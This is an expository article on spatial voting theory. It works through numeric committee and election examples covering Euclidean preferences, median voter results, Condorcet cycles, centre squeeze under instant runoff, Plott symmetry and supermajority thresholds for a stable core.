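# Euclidean Preferences and Spatial Voting Models

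## Ideal points, distance and majority preference

The spatial model of voting represents policies as points on a line, in a plane or in a space of more dimensions. Each voter has a favourite point and chooses whichever of two policies is nearer to it. People who speak of the left, the right and the centre are using a one-dimensional version of the model. Political scientists and economists use it to analyse committees, legislatures and elections, and to infer politicians' positions from recorded votes. The geometry becomes useful when several people vote, because a majority can behave quite unlike its individual members.

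Spatial voting models grew out of Hotelling (1929), who studied two sellers on a street and found that the second would set up almost next door to the first. He added that distance was "only a figurative term" for differences of any kind, such as the sourness of cider, and he thought the same tendency explained why Republican and Democratic platforms looked so alike. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black represented the motions before a committee as points. According to Aldrich's *Duncan Black*, Black hoped to apply the economist's preference schedules and notion of equilibrium to politics. Anthony Downs applied Hotelling's model to party competition in 1957, and the spatial model is often named after him, although Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces the formal theory to Black. In the 1960s Otto Davis and Melvin Hinich extended the model to many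 dimensions and made squared distance its standard measure of a voter's loss.

### Three committee members and two budgets

Suppose a committee of three must decide how much to add to last year's spending on roads and parks. A policy is a pair of numbers in millions of dollars, roads first, so (2, 1) means two million more for roads and one million more for parks. Negative numbers are cuts. The plane of all such pairs is the policy space, which has d = 2 dimensions. Member A wants no change, B wants four million more for roads and no change for parks, and C wants three million more for parks and no change for roads. Their ideal points, the policies they like best, are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3).

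Under Euclidean preferences, a voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer in straight-line distance to their ideal point, and is indifferent if the distances are equal. For the policies x = (0, 1) and y = (2, 0), B's ideal point is about 4.12 from x and 2 from y, so B prefers y. A and C both have ideal points closer to x, so they prefer x.

Euclidean preferences are a strong assumption, even when the road budget is the only issue. The policy space is then a line, and B's ideal point is 4. Black assumed only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that on either side of the peak, a voter likes policies less the further they are from it. B must then prefer 5 to 6 and 3 to 2, but may prefer either 3 or 5 to the other. A member who fears deficits might prefer 2 to 5. A Euclidean voter with the same peak is indifferent between 3 and 5 and always prefers 5 to 2. Under Euclidean preferences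 the ideal point determines a voter's whole ranking, so two voters with the same ideal point never disagree, as they can when preferences are only single-peaked. This is a large part of the model's appeal and also a reason for suspicion.

In a plane, Miller extends single-peakedness by requiring it along every straight line. The policies that a voter likes exactly as much as some given policy then form a closed curve around the ideal point that bends inward everywhere. Euclidean preferences turn that curve into a circle, which means, among other things, that a million too much on roads bothers a member exactly as much as a million too much on parks. (Voters who weigh the two items differently have ellipses instead.)

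### Votes as counts of ideal points

With Euclidean preferences, we can predict a vote between x and y by drawing the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, which is the line that cuts the segment in half at a right angle. Every point on this line is equally far from x and y, and every point on x's side is nearer to x. A voter therefore prefers x to y exactly when the voter's ideal point lies on x's side.

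A voter with ideal point p prefers x to y when |p − x|² < |p − y|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |p|² gives 2p·(y − x) < |y|² − |x|². This is linear in p, so the boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. For x = (0, 1) and y = (2, 0), a member prefers x when twice the road figure in their ideal point, minus the parks figure, is below 1.5. This value is 0 for A, 8 for B and −3 for C, so A and C prefer x and B prefers y.

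A majority vote between two policies is thus a count of ideal points on either side of a line. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, take this fact from a 1972 paper by Davis, Morris DeGroot and Hinich and base their own proofs on it. Policy x beats policy y if more than half of the n voters prefer x. Some bodies require a larger majority of k votes, so x needs at least k ideal points on its side. An ideal point's distance from the line does not affect the count. If B wanted 400 million for roads instead of 4 million, x would still beat y by two votes to one.

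### What a majority would replace

The win set of a policy is the set of all policies that beat it. Take x = (0, 1) and a circle through x around each member's ideal point. Each member prefers the policies inside their own circle to x, so the win set is the region where at least two circles overlap. The radii are 1 for A, 2 for C and about 4.12 for B. A's and C's circles touch only at x, because x lies on the segment between their ideal points, and any policy closer than x to one of those points is farther from the other. B's circle overlaps both, so the win set has two separate lobes. One contains (0.5, 0.5), which beats x with the votes of A and B, and the other contains (1, 2), which beats x with the votes of B and C.

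The core is the set of policies with empty win sets, meaning that no majority prefers another policy to them. In the example, the core is empty. For any policy off the segment between A's and B's ideal points, the nearest point on that segment is closer to both ideal points, so A and B both prefer it, and two votes are a majority. An unbeaten policy would therefore have to lie on the segment between A and B, and by the same argument on the segments between A and C and between B and C. These segments are the sides of a triangle, and no point lies on all three.

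A Condorcet winner is a policy that beats every other policy by majority. With an odd number of voters, this is usually the same as a core policy, but with an even number, a core policy may only tie with some rivals. Suppose the committee gains a fourth member with ideal point (4, 3), so that the ideal points form a rectangle and a majority requires three votes. The centre of the rectangle, (2, 1.5), is now the only policy in the core, because for any rival policy, at least two members are no closer to it than to the centre. But the centre ties with (2, 1), two votes to two, so it is not a Condorcet winner. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello report more generally that, with an even number of voters, if the core is a single policy inside the policy space and coincides with at most one voter's ideal point, then some other policy at least ties with it.

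Membership in the Pareto set is a weaker requirement. The set contains every policy from which no move would help one voter without hurting another. With Euclidean preferences it is the smallest convex region that contains all the ideal points, here the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), including its interior. If a policy lies outside that region, every voter prefers the nearest point in the region. For (3.5, 3.5) the nearest point is (2, 1.5), which is 2.5 from all three members, while (3.5, 3.5) is about 3.54 from B and C and 4.95 from A. If the committee required unanimity, so that k = 3, the whole triangle would be unbeatable. The core grows as the rule gets stricter, and a committee with a large core may be unable to change its current policy.

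### How much distance hurts

The analysis so far assumes only that voters prefer closer policies. This assumption is ordinal, so any loss that rises with distance yields the same votes between two known policies. Many applications also assume a cardinal form, which specifies how much worse a more distant policy is. A voter's utility is minus the distance under linear loss and minus the squared distance under quadratic loss. A third common choice is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, in which utility changes little near the ideal point, drops steeply at middling distances and flattens out far away.

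*The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compares quadratic, linear and Gaussian utility using a legislator who wants no new fighter jets. Under all three, the legislator prefers 998 jets to 1,000. Under quadratic loss, the utility gap between those options is 1,000² − 998² = 3,996, compared with 236 between 58 jets and 60. Under linear loss, both gaps are 2. Under Gaussian utility, the legislator is nearly indifferent between 998 and 1,000 because both are so far from zero.

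The shape of the utility function matters only when voters make mistakes, stay home because the stakes look small, or are uncertain about the policy on offer. Quadratic loss is the traditional choice, largely because it is easy to work with, but it has odd implications for extreme voters. Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, point out that under quadratic loss a Bernie Sanders supporter would vote in the Republican primary, because the gap between two distant Republicans would matter more to them than the gap between two nearby Democrats. Their analysis of ballots from the 2020 American election favours a utility function that flattens with distance, and Carroll and colleagues estimate a nearly Gaussian one for members of Congress.

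The cardinal form also decides which policy is best for the group as a whole, if "best" means the lowest total loss. With quadratic loss the answer is the mean of the ideal points. Write xᵢ for voter i's ideal point, x̄ for the mean and p for any policy. Then

Σ|p − xᵢ|² = Σ|x̄ − xᵢ|² + n|p − x̄|²

because the cross terms contain the sum of the deviations from the mean, which is zero. Only the last term depends on p, and it vanishes when p = x̄. For the committee the mean is (1.33, 1), with a total squared distance of 16.67.

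With linear loss, the total is the sum of distances, or social cost, and the policy that minimises it is the geometric median. Each voter in effect pulls the policy towards their ideal point with the same force, however far away it is, and the minimum lies where the pulls cancel. (It can also lie on one voter's ideal point, if the others' combined pull there is no stronger than one voter's.) Three equal pulls cancel only when they point 120 degrees apart, which for A, B and C happens at about (0.70, 0.75). The social cost there is 6.77, compared with 6.92 at the mean. The two solutions can be far apart when one voter is extreme. If B moves to (40, 0), the mean moves to (13.33, 1), but the geometric median moves only to about (0.86, 1.38).

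Neither point is guaranteed to win a majority vote. The policy x = (0, 1) beats both, because A and C are each a little closer to x than to either point, and B's much larger loss counts for only one vote.

### Uncertainty and squared loss

Quadratic loss also implies risk aversion. Suppose A, who wants no increase in anything, can have (2, 0) for certain or a coin toss between (1, 0) and (3, 0), which gives the same budget on average. A's loss is 2² = 4 from the certain policy, while the expected loss from the toss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. In general, the expected squared distance equals the squared distance to the average outcome plus the variance of the outcome summed over the dimensions, so uncertainty increases the expected loss of a voter with quadratic loss wherever the average lies.

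With linear loss, A is indifferent, because the expected distance is 2 either way. A voter with linear loss is risk-neutral only when all the possible outcomes lie in the same direction from the ideal point. C, whose ideal point is (0, 3), has an expected distance of 3.70 for the same coin toss and 3.61 for the certain policy, so C slightly prefers the certain policy even with linear loss.

The difference matters in practice because a candidate who is vague about policy offers voters something like a lottery. In *An Estimate of Risk Aversion in the U.S. Electorate*, Berinsky and Lewis (2007) estimated voters' attitude to risk instead of assuming it, and did not find the strong aversion that quadratic loss implies.

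### Condorcet's cycle

The empty core in the example is a case of a puzzle that dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, noticed that majorities can contradict themselves even when every voter is consistent. In the version in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022), three voters rank three options so that each option comes first once, second once and third once. The committee ranks the policies x = (0, 1), y = (2, 0) and z = (1, 2) in this way.

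| Member | Squared distance to x | to y | to z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 5 | x, y, z |
| B, at (4, 0) | 17 | 4 | 13 | y, z, x |
| C, at (0, 3) | 4 | 13 | 2 | z, x, y |

A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. Each member ranks the three policies consistently from best to worst, but the majority preference is cyclic, so whichever policy the committee adopts, two members prefer one of the others.

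This cycle arises even though the three members have the simplest preferences the model allows. Elkind and colleagues point out that Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions do not rule out such cycles. Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear when the policies lie on a single line and preferences are single-peaked.

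## Voting on a single dimension and the median voter

Suppose the committee settles the parks budget first and then votes on roads alone, so that every policy is a point on a line. A and C want no change and B wants four million more, so "no change" beats every other policy by two votes to one. There is no longer a cycle, as Black's theorem implies.

### Why the median wins

Suppose a committee has five members, with ideal points at 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12 million dollars of extra road spending. The middle ideal point is 4 million, with two members on either side. Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, called this point the median optimum. With an odd number n of voters, it is the (n + 1)/2-th ideal point, counting from either end.

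The median voter theorem holds that if n is odd and preferences on a line are single-peaked, the median ideal point beats every other policy. If a rival policy y lies above the median, the voters with ideal points at or below the median all prefer the median to y, because it is either their ideal point or lies between their ideal point and y. There are at least (n + 1)/2 of these voters, which is a majority. If y lies below the median, the same argument applies to the voters with ideal points at or above the median. In the committee, 4 beats 5 with the votes of the members at 0, 1 and 4, and it beats 3 with the votes of the members at 4, 6 and 12.

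The median is therefore a Condorcet winner. The mean, 4.6 here, loses to the median, 4, by at least three votes to two. On a line, the median is also the geometric median, so it has the lowest social cost, 17 here compared with 17.6 at the mean.

### Why the majority cannot cycle

Even when one policy beats all others, the rest could still form a cycle. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof that single-peaked preferences rule this out too. Of any three policies on a line, one lies between the other two, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks that one last. If the three form a cycle, the middle policy, b, loses to one of the others, a, and a loses to the third, c. Two majorities of the same committee always share at least one member, so somebody prefers both c to a and a to b. That member ranks b last, which contradicts single-peakedness.

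Miller shows that on a line, if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, which rules out longer cycles as well. The proof works for any rule that requires more than half of the votes.

The majority's ranking need not be the median voter's ranking, however. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, four options lie on a line in the order a, b, c, d. The first voter ranks them a, b, c, d; the second b, c, d, a; and the third c, b, a, d. The second is the median voter, and that voter's favourite, b, beats every other option by majority vote. But the majority's full ranking is b, c, a, d, which none of the three voters holds. It places a above d, whereas the median voter places d above a.

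### What Euclidean preferences add

Single-peaked preferences allow a majority to defeat the policy the median voter prefers, but Euclidean preferences do not. Consider a vote between 2 and 7 in the five-member committee, whose median member is at 4. Under single-peakedness, the members at 0 and 1 must prefer 2 and the member at 12 must prefer 7, but the members at 4 and 6 could prefer either, because their ideal points lie between the two policies. If both prefer 7, it wins by three votes to two. If the member at 4 prefers 7 but the member at 6 prefers 2, thinking that anything above 6 would mean a new tax, then 2 wins against the wishes of the median voter.

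With Euclidean preferences, each voter prefers the alternative closer to their ideal point, so their vote depends on which side of the midpoint they are on. The midpoint between 2 and 7 is 4.5, so the members at 0, 1 and 4 prefer 2, which wins by three votes to two. In general, if x is below y, everyone with an ideal point below the midpoint prefers x. If the median voter is below the midpoint, so is everyone further down, and together they are a majority, so x wins. If the median voter is above it, y wins by the same reasoning. If the median voter is exactly at the midpoint, neither alternative gets a majority. So x beats y exactly when the median voter prefers x.

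The majority thus ranks all policies by their distance from the median. Once the median is known, the other voters' positions in effect don't matter, as Miller notes. Among 0, 2, 7 and 10, the distances from the median at 4 are 4, 2, 3 and 6, so the majority's order is 2, 7, 0, 10. The win set of 7 runs from 7 to 1, its mirror image across the median.

This result is the basis for the prediction that two candidates competing for a majority will converge on the median. It also underlies the appeal of choosing the median as a voting rule, since voters then have no reason to lie about their ideal points.

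### Rules that need more than a bare majority

If a policy needs k votes to replace another, two members matter instead of one, and Miller calls them the pivots. The left pivot has the (n − k + 1)-th ideal point from the left, and the right pivot has the k-th. If the five-member committee requires four votes, the pivots are the members at 1 and 6.

No policy at or between the pivots can lose. The members at 0 and 1 oppose any increase, so an increase gets at most three votes, and the members at 6 and 12 likewise oppose any cut. Any policy outside this interval can lose. For example, everyone except the member at 12 prefers 6 to 9. Under Euclidean preferences, x beats y exactly when both pivots prefer x, so the policies that beat 9 are those between 3 and 9.

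Under the stricter rule, the outcome depends on the starting point. If current spending is 1, it stays at 1 even though three of the five members would like to raise it, and it would still stay there if the median member's ideal point moved from 4 to 6. Under simple majority rule, spending would move with that ideal point.

The same effect occurs on a smaller scale with an even number of voters. If the member at 12 leaves, a majority of the remaining four is three votes, and the pivots are the two middle members, at 1 and 4. Every policy from 1 to 4 is unbeaten, but none is a Condorcet winner, since any two of them tie at two votes each. Victories still cannot form a cycle, but ties need not be transitive. Under Euclidean preferences, 4 ties with both 0.5 and 1, yet 1 beats 0.5 by three votes to one.

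### How the central candidate can lose

Black's theorem concerns votes between two policies at a time. In most elections, voters cast a single ballot on a short list of candidates, and whether the median voter's favourite wins depends on the voting rule. With Euclidean preferences on a line, a Condorcet rule (any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one) elects the candidate nearest the median. Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, may elect someone else. So may instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each.

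In a simple example, a large electorate is spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, so the median is 0.5. Three candidates stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7, and each gets the votes of the people closest to them.

| Candidate | First choices | After the centre's elimination | Share in a two-way race with the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, at 0.25 | 37.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Centre, at 0.5 | 22.5% | – | – |
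| Right, at 0.7 | 40% | 52.5% | 40% |

The centre candidate would beat one rival by 62.5% to 37.5% and the other by 60% to 40% in head-to-head contests, but comes last in the first count. Right wins under both plurality and instant runoff. This is called a centre squeeze. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. Nick Begich stood between Mary Peltola on the left and Sarah Palin on the right, and would have beaten either of them head to head. He had the fewest first choices, so instant runoff eliminated him, and Peltola then defeated Palin.

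Instant runoff does limit how far the winner can be from the centre. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, prove that with voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, if any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the winner comes from that interval. Suppose eliminations have left only one candidate there, at or to the left of the centre. Even if rivals stand just outside both ends of the interval, more than a third of voters are closest to this candidate. Each rival below 1/6 has less than a third, so those rivals are eliminated before this candidate. The candidate is then nearer the centre than any remaining rival, and wins. No narrower symmetric interval has this property.

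Plurality has no comparable protection. Tomlinson and colleagues show that a candidate anywhere except the two end points can win if enough others crowd the rest of the line and split the votes there. But *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that instant runoff loses its protection too when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a box of any higher dimension.

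McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, show that when preferences are single-peaked and voters rank all three candidates, instant runoff never elects the one with the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, and if one of the outer two wins, a majority must prefer that candidate to the other, and so ranks the other last. In their simulations, some models with very polarised voters have instant runoff electing the candidate with the highest social cost more than 20% of the time, though most of their figures for weak winners lie between 0% and 5%.

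The practical effect of the choice of rule depends on how voters fill in their ballots. McCune and colleagues placed voters on a line using answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and simulated 100,000 elections per state for each version of their model. With four candidates, polarised electorates and complete rankings, the average instant-runoff winner was about 41% further from the median than the average Condorcet winner (0.142 against 0.101, on a line of length 1). The gap fell to about 3% when voters ranked only candidates within 0.26 of themselves, and to about 6% when some voters also abstained and misjudged the candidates' positions.

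The gap closed mainly because the Condorcet winners moved outwards, to an average distance of 0.144 with the shortened ballots. A ballot that leaves out a centrist gives that candidate no support against the others it omits, so the count no longer reflects the voter's full ranking. The size of the effect depends on the distance cut-off, which the researchers themselves question. Under their rule, a voter at −0.5 with candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would rank only the first, though the voter might well want to rank the third last. When voters shortened their ballots at random instead, the gap between the two rules stayed wider in Michigan, the state whose results the researchers plot in most detail.

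### When staying home helps

The example above also shows the no-show paradox, in which voters can get a result they prefer by not voting. Suppose the leftmost 16% of voters, all of whom support Left, stay home. Left's share falls from 37.5 to 21.5 points, below Centre's 22.5, so Left is eliminated first. The remaining Left voters prefer Centre, who now beats Right by 44 points to 40. The voters who stayed home prefer Centre to Right, so they gained by not voting.

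The no-show paradox, in which voters get a result they prefer by staying home, cannot occur on a line under a Condorcet rule. Suppose a wins and some voters who prefer b to a stay home. They would have voted for b against a, so their absence only increases a's lead over b. The remaining voters still have single-peaked preferences, so some candidate is unbeaten, and it cannot be b because b loses to a.

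Under instant runoff, by contrast, voters can sometimes gain by abstaining. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, generated electorates of 100 voters with Euclidean preferences on a line and searched by computer for groups that could do so. Such groups existed in about 32% of electorates with three candidates, 71% with five and 98% with ten. Their members were often at or near the extremes.

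These rates are much higher than earlier work on real elections would suggest, partly because of the set-up. Mohsin spaced the candidates evenly and drew the voters uniformly, so every candidate began with roughly the same number of first choices and a few absences could change who was eliminated first. When he made every single-peaked ranking equally likely, which concentrates support in the middle, the rate with 100 voters was zero for three candidates and 45% for ten. Even where such a group exists, its members may not be able to find each other. But abstaining may be more likely to help than hurt voters who know only where the candidates stand. In simulated elections with five candidates, when three voters who ranked the second candidate from the left first and the leftmost second abstained, the result improved for them in 14% of elections and worsened in about 1%.

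### Filling several seats

Bloc voting fills several seats at once by giving each voter as many votes as there are seats. A centrist can lose under this system too. In *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences*, Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026) give an example with 61 voters, two seats and five candidates, labelled A to E from left to right.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | B, A, C, D, E |
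| 10 | C, B, A, D, E |
| 11 | C, D, E, B, A |
| 20 | D, E, C, B, A |

Each voter supports the first two names on their list. B gets 30 votes, D 31 and C 21, so B and D win the seats. Yet C would beat either of them 41 to 20 in a two-way vote.

Calver and colleagues prove that if there are at least half as many seats as candidates, the winners are always neighbours on the line and each of them beats every loser head to head. With fewer seats, this is not guaranteed. In their simulations with five candidates and Euclidean preferences, bloc voting for three seats always chose the top three in the majority's ranking. For two seats, it chose the top two about 63% of the time when the voters formed a single bell curve, and 28% of the time when they formed two camps. With two camps, candidates B and D won together in 42% of the elections.

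## When a policy in several dimensions can withstand every majority

On a line, the median ideal point beats every other policy. On a plane, we can order committee members by what they want for roads, by what they want for parks, or by any weighted sum of the two, and each ordering has its own median. A policy withstands every majority only if it lies at the median of every such ordering.

### Median lines

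A median line has at most half of the ideal points on either side. In the committee of A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3), the line through A and C is a median line because B is the only point off it. The line of slope −1 through C is another, with A on one side and B on the other. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line for each slope. It passes through the middle ideal point when the points are ordered in the direction perpendicular to the line.

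When n is odd, any policy p off a median line loses to q, the nearest point on that line. The segment from p to q meets the median line at a right angle, so the segment's perpendicular bisector runs parallel to the line, halfway between it and p. Every ideal point on the median line or beyond it is therefore closer to q than to p. At most half of the ideal points lie on p's side of the median line, so at least half lie on it or beyond it, which is a majority because n is odd. In the committee, (1, 1) loses to (0, 1), its nearest point on the line through A and C, because A and C both vote for (0, 1).

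An unbeaten policy must therefore lie on every median line. Conversely, if every median line passes through p, then p beats any rival y. A majority of the ideal points lie either on the median line at right angles to the segment from p to y or on the side of it away from y, and all of them are closer to p than to y. So with an odd number of voters, an unbeaten policy is always a Condorcet winner. The committee's core is empty because all three sides of its triangle are median lines, and no point lies on all three. The same argument works with median planes in three dimensions and median hyperplanes in higher dimensions.

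### Plott's symmetry condition

Requiring every median line to pass through one point p restricts where the voters can be. When n is odd, there is one median line for each slope, and each passes through at least one ideal point. Only finitely many of these lines can pass through an ideal point other than p, so p must itself be some voter's ideal point.

Assume that only one voter has ideal point p. Draw a line through p and some other ideal point, and suppose that a ideal points lie on the line on one side of p and b on the other. If we turn the line very slightly clockwise about p, the a points fall on one side of the line and the b points on the other. If we turn it slightly anticlockwise instead, they swap sides. In both positions the line must be a median line with exactly (n − 1)/2 ideal points on each side. No other ideal point changes sides between the two positions, so a must equal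 b.

The other ideal points therefore pair off, with the two members of each pair in exactly opposite directions from p. Charles Plott published this condition in 1967 for preferences more general than Euclidean ones, and Miller notes that Black and R. A. Newing had anticipated it in 1951. Plott symmetry is also sufficient for p to withstand every majority. Because p lies on the segment between the members of each pair, no rival can be closer than p to both of them, so a rival gets at most (n − 1)/2 votes.

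Suppose a committee of five has ideal points (0, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −1). The second and third members want to move roads in opposite directions, and the last two want to move parks in opposite directions, so (0, 0) is unbeaten. The members of a pair need not be equally far from the centre, so (0, 0) would still be unbeaten if the last member's ideal point moved to (0, −5).

A small sideways move, however, can empty the core. Suppose the last ideal point shifts from (0, −1) to (0.2, −1), so that this member also wants 200,000 dollars more for roads. The policy (0.1, 0.01) then beats (0, 0) by three votes to two, with the support of the members at (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0.2, −1). No other policy can replace (0, 0) in the core, because the other four ideal points are corners of the Pareto set, and a corner cannot lie between two other ideal points. A shift one thousandth as large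 would also empty the core, though the policies that beat (0, 0) would lie closer to it.

James Enelow and Melvin Hinich showed in 1983 that the pairing is not necessary when several voters share the central ideal point. It is then enough that fewer than half of all ideal points lie on each side of every line through that point. Suppose two new members with ideal points at (1, 1) join A, B and C. The original three do not pair off around (1, 1), but it lies inside their triangle, so any line through it has at most two of them on one side. A rival can therefore attract at most two of the five votes, and (1, 1) is unbeaten.

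### How often the condition holds

Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019) recount in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* that, with an odd number of voters in two or more dimensions, the configurations that have a core have measure zero. If we drew the ideal points at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a core would be zero. They also report that a single median hyperplane that misses a policy proves the policy is not in the core, but confirming that a policy is in the core is co-NP-complete when the number of dimensions is large. This means that nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

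Symmetry is still needed when the electorate is large. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) treats the voters as a continuous mass. With Euclidean preferences, its condition for a policy to withstand every majority is that any wedge with its tip at the policy, or cone in higher dimensions, contains as many voters as the opposite one. The centre of a rectangle with evenly spread voters meets this condition. No point in an evenly filled triangle does, although the centroid comes fairly close.

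### The central voter as the whole electorate

Davis, DeGroot and Hinich proved in 1972 that where Plott symmetry holds, the majority prefers y to z exactly when y is closer to the central ideal point, so the majority ranks all policies as the central voter does. To see why, suppose that the central voter is on y's side of the bisector between y and z. The line through the central ideal point parallel to the bisector is a median line, so a majority of voters have ideal points on it or on the side further from the bisector, and all of these voters prefer y.

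In the symmetric committee of five, (1, 1) is about 1.41 from the centre and (−1, −1.5) is about 1.80 from it. The members at (2, 0) and (0, 3) prefer the first, those at (−1, 0) and (0, −1) prefer the second, and the member at (0, 0) breaks the tie in favour of the first. The majority's ranking cannot cycle because it always matches the central member's. The converse also holds, because if the majority always agreed with one voter, that voter's ideal point would be unbeaten, which requires Plott symmetry.

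### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters, a majority needs n/2 + 1 votes, and this makes an unbeaten policy a little easier to find. Four voters in a plane always have one. If their ideal points form a four-sided figure with no inward corner, the diagonals cross at some point z. Any line through z has at most one end of each diagonal on either side, so a rival to z gets at most two votes, and it needs three. If instead one ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, a line through that inner point has at most two of the others on either side, so the inner ideal point is unbeaten. (Four ideal points on a single line leave the interval between the middle two unbeaten.)

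A small shift in the voters' ideal points moves this core but does not eliminate it. When a fourth member with ideal point (4, 3) joined A, B and C, the unbeaten policy was (2, 1.5), where the diagonals cross. If that member's ideal point shifts to (3, 3), the unbeaten policy moves to about (1.71, 1.71).

With six or more voters the advantage mostly disappears, because three or more lines must then meet at one point, as Miller points out. Martin and colleagues describe exceptions in which an odd number of ideal points lie at the corners of a regular polygon and one more lies at its centre. With a pentagon, a line through the centre has at most three of the six ideal points on either side, and a rival needs four votes, so the centre remains unbeaten even if every ideal point moves slightly. The chance of a core in a random plane configuration still falls rapidly towards zero as the number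 of voters grows. In three or more dimensions it is zero for even numbers of voters too.

The rectangle's centre is unbeaten but only ties with some rivals. With an even number of voters, the same is true of any policy z that is the only one in the core, lies inside the policy space and is the ideal point of at most one voter. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022) prove this for a broad class of smooth preferences in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters*. In the Euclidean case, each voter has a favourite point on any line through z. For a voter whose ideal point is not z, that favourite is z only if the line is at right angles to the direction from z to the ideal point, which in a plane is true of just one line per voter. On every other line, all the voters, or all but one, have their favourite point to one side of z or the other. One side must then contain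 exactly half of the voters, since more than half would defeat z. A rival close enough to z on that side gets half of the votes and ties with z.

Because of the tie, a majority may be unable to move to z directly. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello proved in September 2026 that a finite chain of majority votes can still lead there from any starting policy. They assume Euclidean preferences, at least four voters, distinct ideal points of which no three lie on a line, and a single interior core policy z that is nobody's ideal point.

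For the rectangle of ideal points, two votes can move the policy from (2, 1) to the centre. The first replaces (2, 1) with (2.2, 1.25), which the members at (4, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 3) prefer. The second replaces (2.2, 1.25) with (2, 1.5), which the members at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 3) prefer.

The general proof uses the lines that join opposite voters and cross at the core policy. In a plane, if a policy y lies off one of these lines, every policy strictly between y and its mirror image across the line beats y. The two voters on the line prefer it to y, and so does one voter from each remaining pair, which makes n/2 + 1 votes. Such moves first bring the policy close to the core and then carry it around the core in a spiral. The policies that the core policy fails to beat form separate lobes that touch only at the core. Eventually a step of the spiral goes from one lobe to another, and the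 committee can stop in the gap between them, where the core policy wins the next vote.

The theorem assumes that members vote sincerely at every step, and it does not guarantee that anyone would propose the right steps. But once the committee has reached the core, no majority will vote to leave it. If there is no core, similar chains of votes can lead to almost any policy.

### Supermajorities and the two-thirds threshold

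A committee can also protect policies by requiring more votes to change them. If a change needs k votes, any group of k voters is a winning coalition, and its region is the smallest convex region containing its members' ideal points. As with the Pareto set, a policy outside this region loses to the nearest point in it. A policy inside every winning coalition's region cannot lose, because a line separates it from the ideal points of any rival's supporters, so those supporters cannot include a winning coalition. The core is therefore the set of points common to all these regions.

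In the plane, such a common point always exists if k is more than two thirds of n. Each coalition then leaves out fewer than a third of the voters, so any three coalitions together leave out fewer than n. At least one voter therefore belongs to all three, and this voter's ideal point lies in all three regions. By Eduard Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite number of convex regions in the plane share a point, then all of them share a point. In d dimensions, Helly's theorem requires every d + 1 regions to share a point, and the same counting argument gives the result Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979, that the core is never empty if k exceeds dn/(d + 1).

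The threshold cannot be lower without further assumptions. Suppose nine voters have their ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), with three voters at each. With k = 6, which is exactly two thirds, the six voters at any two corners can replace every policy off the side between them. No policy lies on all three sides, so the core is empty. With k = 7, every winning coalition includes someone from each corner, so every policy in the triangle is unbeaten. The same construction works in d dimensions with d + 1 corners.

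Greenberg's requirement rises quickly, to three quarters of the votes for three issues and more than 90% for ten. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, observe that constitutions and corporate charters very rarely demand more than 70%, although elections often involve dozens of issues. One explanation is that real electorates do not gather in equal groups at the corners of a triangle. Miller plots 435 ideal points, the size of the US House of Representatives, scattered around a single centre, and finds that a core exists with a winning majority of only 230 votes, or 53%. The same is true when he splits the points into two polarised clusters of 218 and 217.

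### The 64% rule

Without an assumption about how voters are distributed, the majority required to guarantee an unbeatable policy rises toward unanimity as the number of dimensions grows. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1988) shows that if attitudes in the population are similar enough, requiring a 64% majority guarantees such a policy in any number of dimensions and eliminates all voting cycles. The mean of the voters' ideal points is then unbeatable.

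Suppose that voters are spread evenly over a convex region. A rival's supporters all lie on the far side of a bisector, and a parallel line through the mean has at least as many voters on that side. So the most a rival can win is the largest share of the region that lies on one side of a line through its mean. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), the mean is (1.33, 1). The horizontal line through it cuts off a smaller triangle at the top with two thirds of the height and therefore 4/9 of the area, which leaves 5/9 below. A slightly smaller parks budget would thus win almost 56% of the votes against the mean, but no rival can win more. According to a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are the worst case. For voters spread evenly over any convex region in d dimensions, no rival can win more than

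1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

of the votes. This is 5/9 in the plane, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, as d grows.

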